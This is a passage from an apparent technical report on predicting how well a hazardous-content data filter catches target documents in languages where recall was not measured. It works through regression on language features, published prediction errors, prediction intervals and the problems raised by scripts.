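Translated questions, like translated test sets, cover only what was in the originals. If an old Uzbek manual describes a method that WMDP doesn't mention, the model could learn it without its score changing. The test is still worth running on any model the developer trains anyway, because an unexpectedly high score in one language would be a good reason to look for missed documents, starting with that language.

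### Predicting recall from features of a language

For most languages, a developer will have neither labelled documents nor a separate training run. The remaining option is to measure recall in some languages and predict it in the others. A simple model for the recall *R* in language *l* is

$$\log\frac{R_l}{1-R_l} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 \log T_l + \beta_2 Q_l + \beta_3 S_l + u_l$$

where *T* is the amount of text in that language that the classifier's underlying model learned from, *Q* is a score for machine translation quality, and *S* is 1 for a non-Latin script and 0 otherwise. The logarithm on the left keeps predicted recall between 0 and 100%. The last term, *u*, is whatever the features don't explain.

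The standard test leaves out one language at a time. For example, a developer with measurements in twelve languages sets Turkish aside, fits the model to the other eleven, predicts recall in Turkish, and compares the prediction with the measured value. The developer repeats this for each language and averages the errors. The published errors below come from language tasks other than hazard filtering, so they are only a rough guide to how accurate the predictions would be for a hazard filter.

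In *Predicting Performance for Natural Language Processing Tasks*, Xia, Anastasopoulos and colleagues (2020) predicted performance on nine tasks from features including training data size, vocabulary overlap and several measures of distance between languages. When they predicted scores for translating talks into English, their typical error was 6.0 points on BLEU, a standard translation score. Ten translation researchers who saw the same data had an error of 7.3, and predicting the average every time gave 12.6. Features of a language therefore carry useful information, and experts' intuition is not obviously better.

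Later results for languages left out entirely are less encouraging. In *Predicting the Performance of Multilingual NLP Models*, Srinivasan, Sitaram and colleagues (2021) report that their predicted scores were off by an average of about 2 points on a reasoning task and 10 to 15 points on two tasks that label individual words. Scores on the reasoning task were easy to predict because they hardly varied between languages, and guessing the average also worked well. The larger errors are more relevant to a filter with an English keyword list, because its recall probably varies a lot between languages.

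*ProxyLM* (Anugraha, Winata and colleagues, 2024) includes a test closer to a hazard filter, using classifiers that sort requests in 51 languages by what the user wants. For one language model, accuracy predictions from features alone were typically off by 7.6 percentage points when other results from the same language were available, and by 15.7 when the whole language was new. For another model, the errors were 1.9 and 5.8 points. Adding the scores of much smaller models on the same task reduced the errors for new languages to 11.1 and 4.4 points, respectively. This saves computing time, but scoring the small models still requires labelled text in the language.

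The newest figures come from *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic* (Enevoldsen, Herchert and colleagues, 2026), which tested models on school maths problems in 15 languages. For a language left out of the fit, the researchers predicted the models' average score to within 3.2 points and a single model's score to within 6.0. Their language features explained 92% of the variation between languages, but only 23% of the variation in how individual models did in particular languages. In the worst case, a model predicted to score 75% in English scored 23%.

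A developer wants to know about one particular filter, so the relevant error is the one for a single model. The developer also has less data, because testing one filter in twelve languages gives only twelve data points, while Enevoldsen and colleagues had 768 combinations of model and language.

### Few measured languages and unusual scripts

With so few data points, a more elaborate method can easily do worse than guessing the average. *Multi Task Learning For Zero Shot Performance Prediction of Multilingual Models* (Ahuja, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) compared prediction methods on 11 tasks. On tasks with results in ten or fewer languages, XGBoost, a widely used method, had an average error of 6.2 points, compared with 5.5 for using the average of the other languages. The best method reduced the error to 4.0 by also using each language's results on other tasks. The developer of a hazard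 filter could likewise use test results from a toxicity or privacy filter, provided that the filters perform worse in the same languages.

The measured languages also don't represent the ones that need predictions. Developers can measure recall most easily in languages with experts and good translation, such as French or German, but they need predictions for languages like Uzbek. Leaving out French and predicting it from German and Spanish therefore overstates how well the method will work for Uzbek. Ahuja and colleagues ran a more realistic test by fitting only on high-resource languages and predicting the rest. In that test, two standard methods did worse than the simple average for one of the two language models they studied.

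The usual formula for a prediction interval shows how both problems widen it. If the fit is on recall itself, for simplicity, the interval for a new language is

$$\hat{R} \pm t \, s \, \sqrt{1 + h}$$

Here *s* is the typical size of what the features leave unexplained, and *h* measures how unusual the new language's features are compared with those of the measured languages. The multiplier *t* grows when there are few data points for each coefficient. With the four coefficients above and *s* at 8 percentage points, the 95% intervals are:

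| Measured languages | Typical new language | Unusual new language |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | ±27 points (*h* = 0.5) | ±38 points (*h* = 2) |
| 40 | ±17 points (*h* = 0.1) | ±19 points (*h* = 0.4) |

With 40 measured languages and a predicted recall of 80%, the interval for a typical language runs from 63% to 97%, so the filter might miss anywhere from 3% to 37% of the target documents. Measuring more languages would not help much, because the interval can't shrink below about ±16 points unless the developer finds features that predict recall better. The recall figures used for fitting are also estimates, often based on translated documents. *Beyond Static Models and Test Sets* (2022) warns that translated data can misstate how well a model works on real text, and any such error would carry over into the predictions.

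Prediction is harder still for a language whose script none of the measured languages use. If Amharic is unmeasured and is the only language in the corpus written in Ethiopic script, a developer who gives each script its own coefficient has no data to estimate the one for Ethiopic. The model above avoids this problem by treating all non-Latin scripts alike, which assumes that Ethiopic affects the filter in the same way as Cyrillic.

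Script may matter less than this suggests. *Zero-Compute Cross-Lingual Transferability Estimation Using Typological Feature Proxies* (Harmsen, Garst and colleagues, 2026) used grammatical features to predict how much training on one language helps with another. Across 24 languages, the predictions had a correlation of about 0.7 with the measured values, and leaving out every language with a given script did not make them worse. The correlation fell to 0.41 when both languages in a pair were new. *Evaluating Metalinguistic Knowledge in Large Language Models across the World's Languages* (2026) found that measures of a language's digital resources best predicted how well models answer questions about it, followed by similarity to English. Language family was the weakest predictor.

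Those studies measured general language ability, though, and how a filter treats a script can depend on the filter's own training. When the training data for the guard in *HaloGuard 1.0* changed, for example, the guard went from missing translated requests to over-flagging non-Latin text. A script coefficient estimated from the first version would have had the wrong sign for the second.

One language can also have more than one script. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) tested moderation tools on implicit hate speech in eleven languages, and one small guard model was worst at separating harmful from harmless text in romanised Hindi and Arabic. A developer who predicts recall for Hindi from the amount of Hindi text online would get the same number for both scripts. In the same study, the keyword list's errors depended on how well it covered each language. Where it missed less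 hate speech, it flagged more harmless text. For a hazard filter, the number of listed terms that appear in ordinary scientific papers in a language might therefore predict the keyword stage's recall better than script does. The developer can count those terms without an expert.

A few labelled examples in the new language can improve a prediction. Enevoldsen and colleagues reduced their error for a single model from 6.0 to 4.2 points by adding its results on ten problem templates in that language. Suppose a hazard filter's predicted recall has a typical error of 8 points, and the developer checks whether the filter catches ten known target documents in the language. If recall is around 80%, an estimate from the ten documents alone has a typical error of about 13 points, but combining it with the prediction reduces the error to about 7 points. The ten documents must come from somewhere other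 than the filter's own removals to avoid verification bias.
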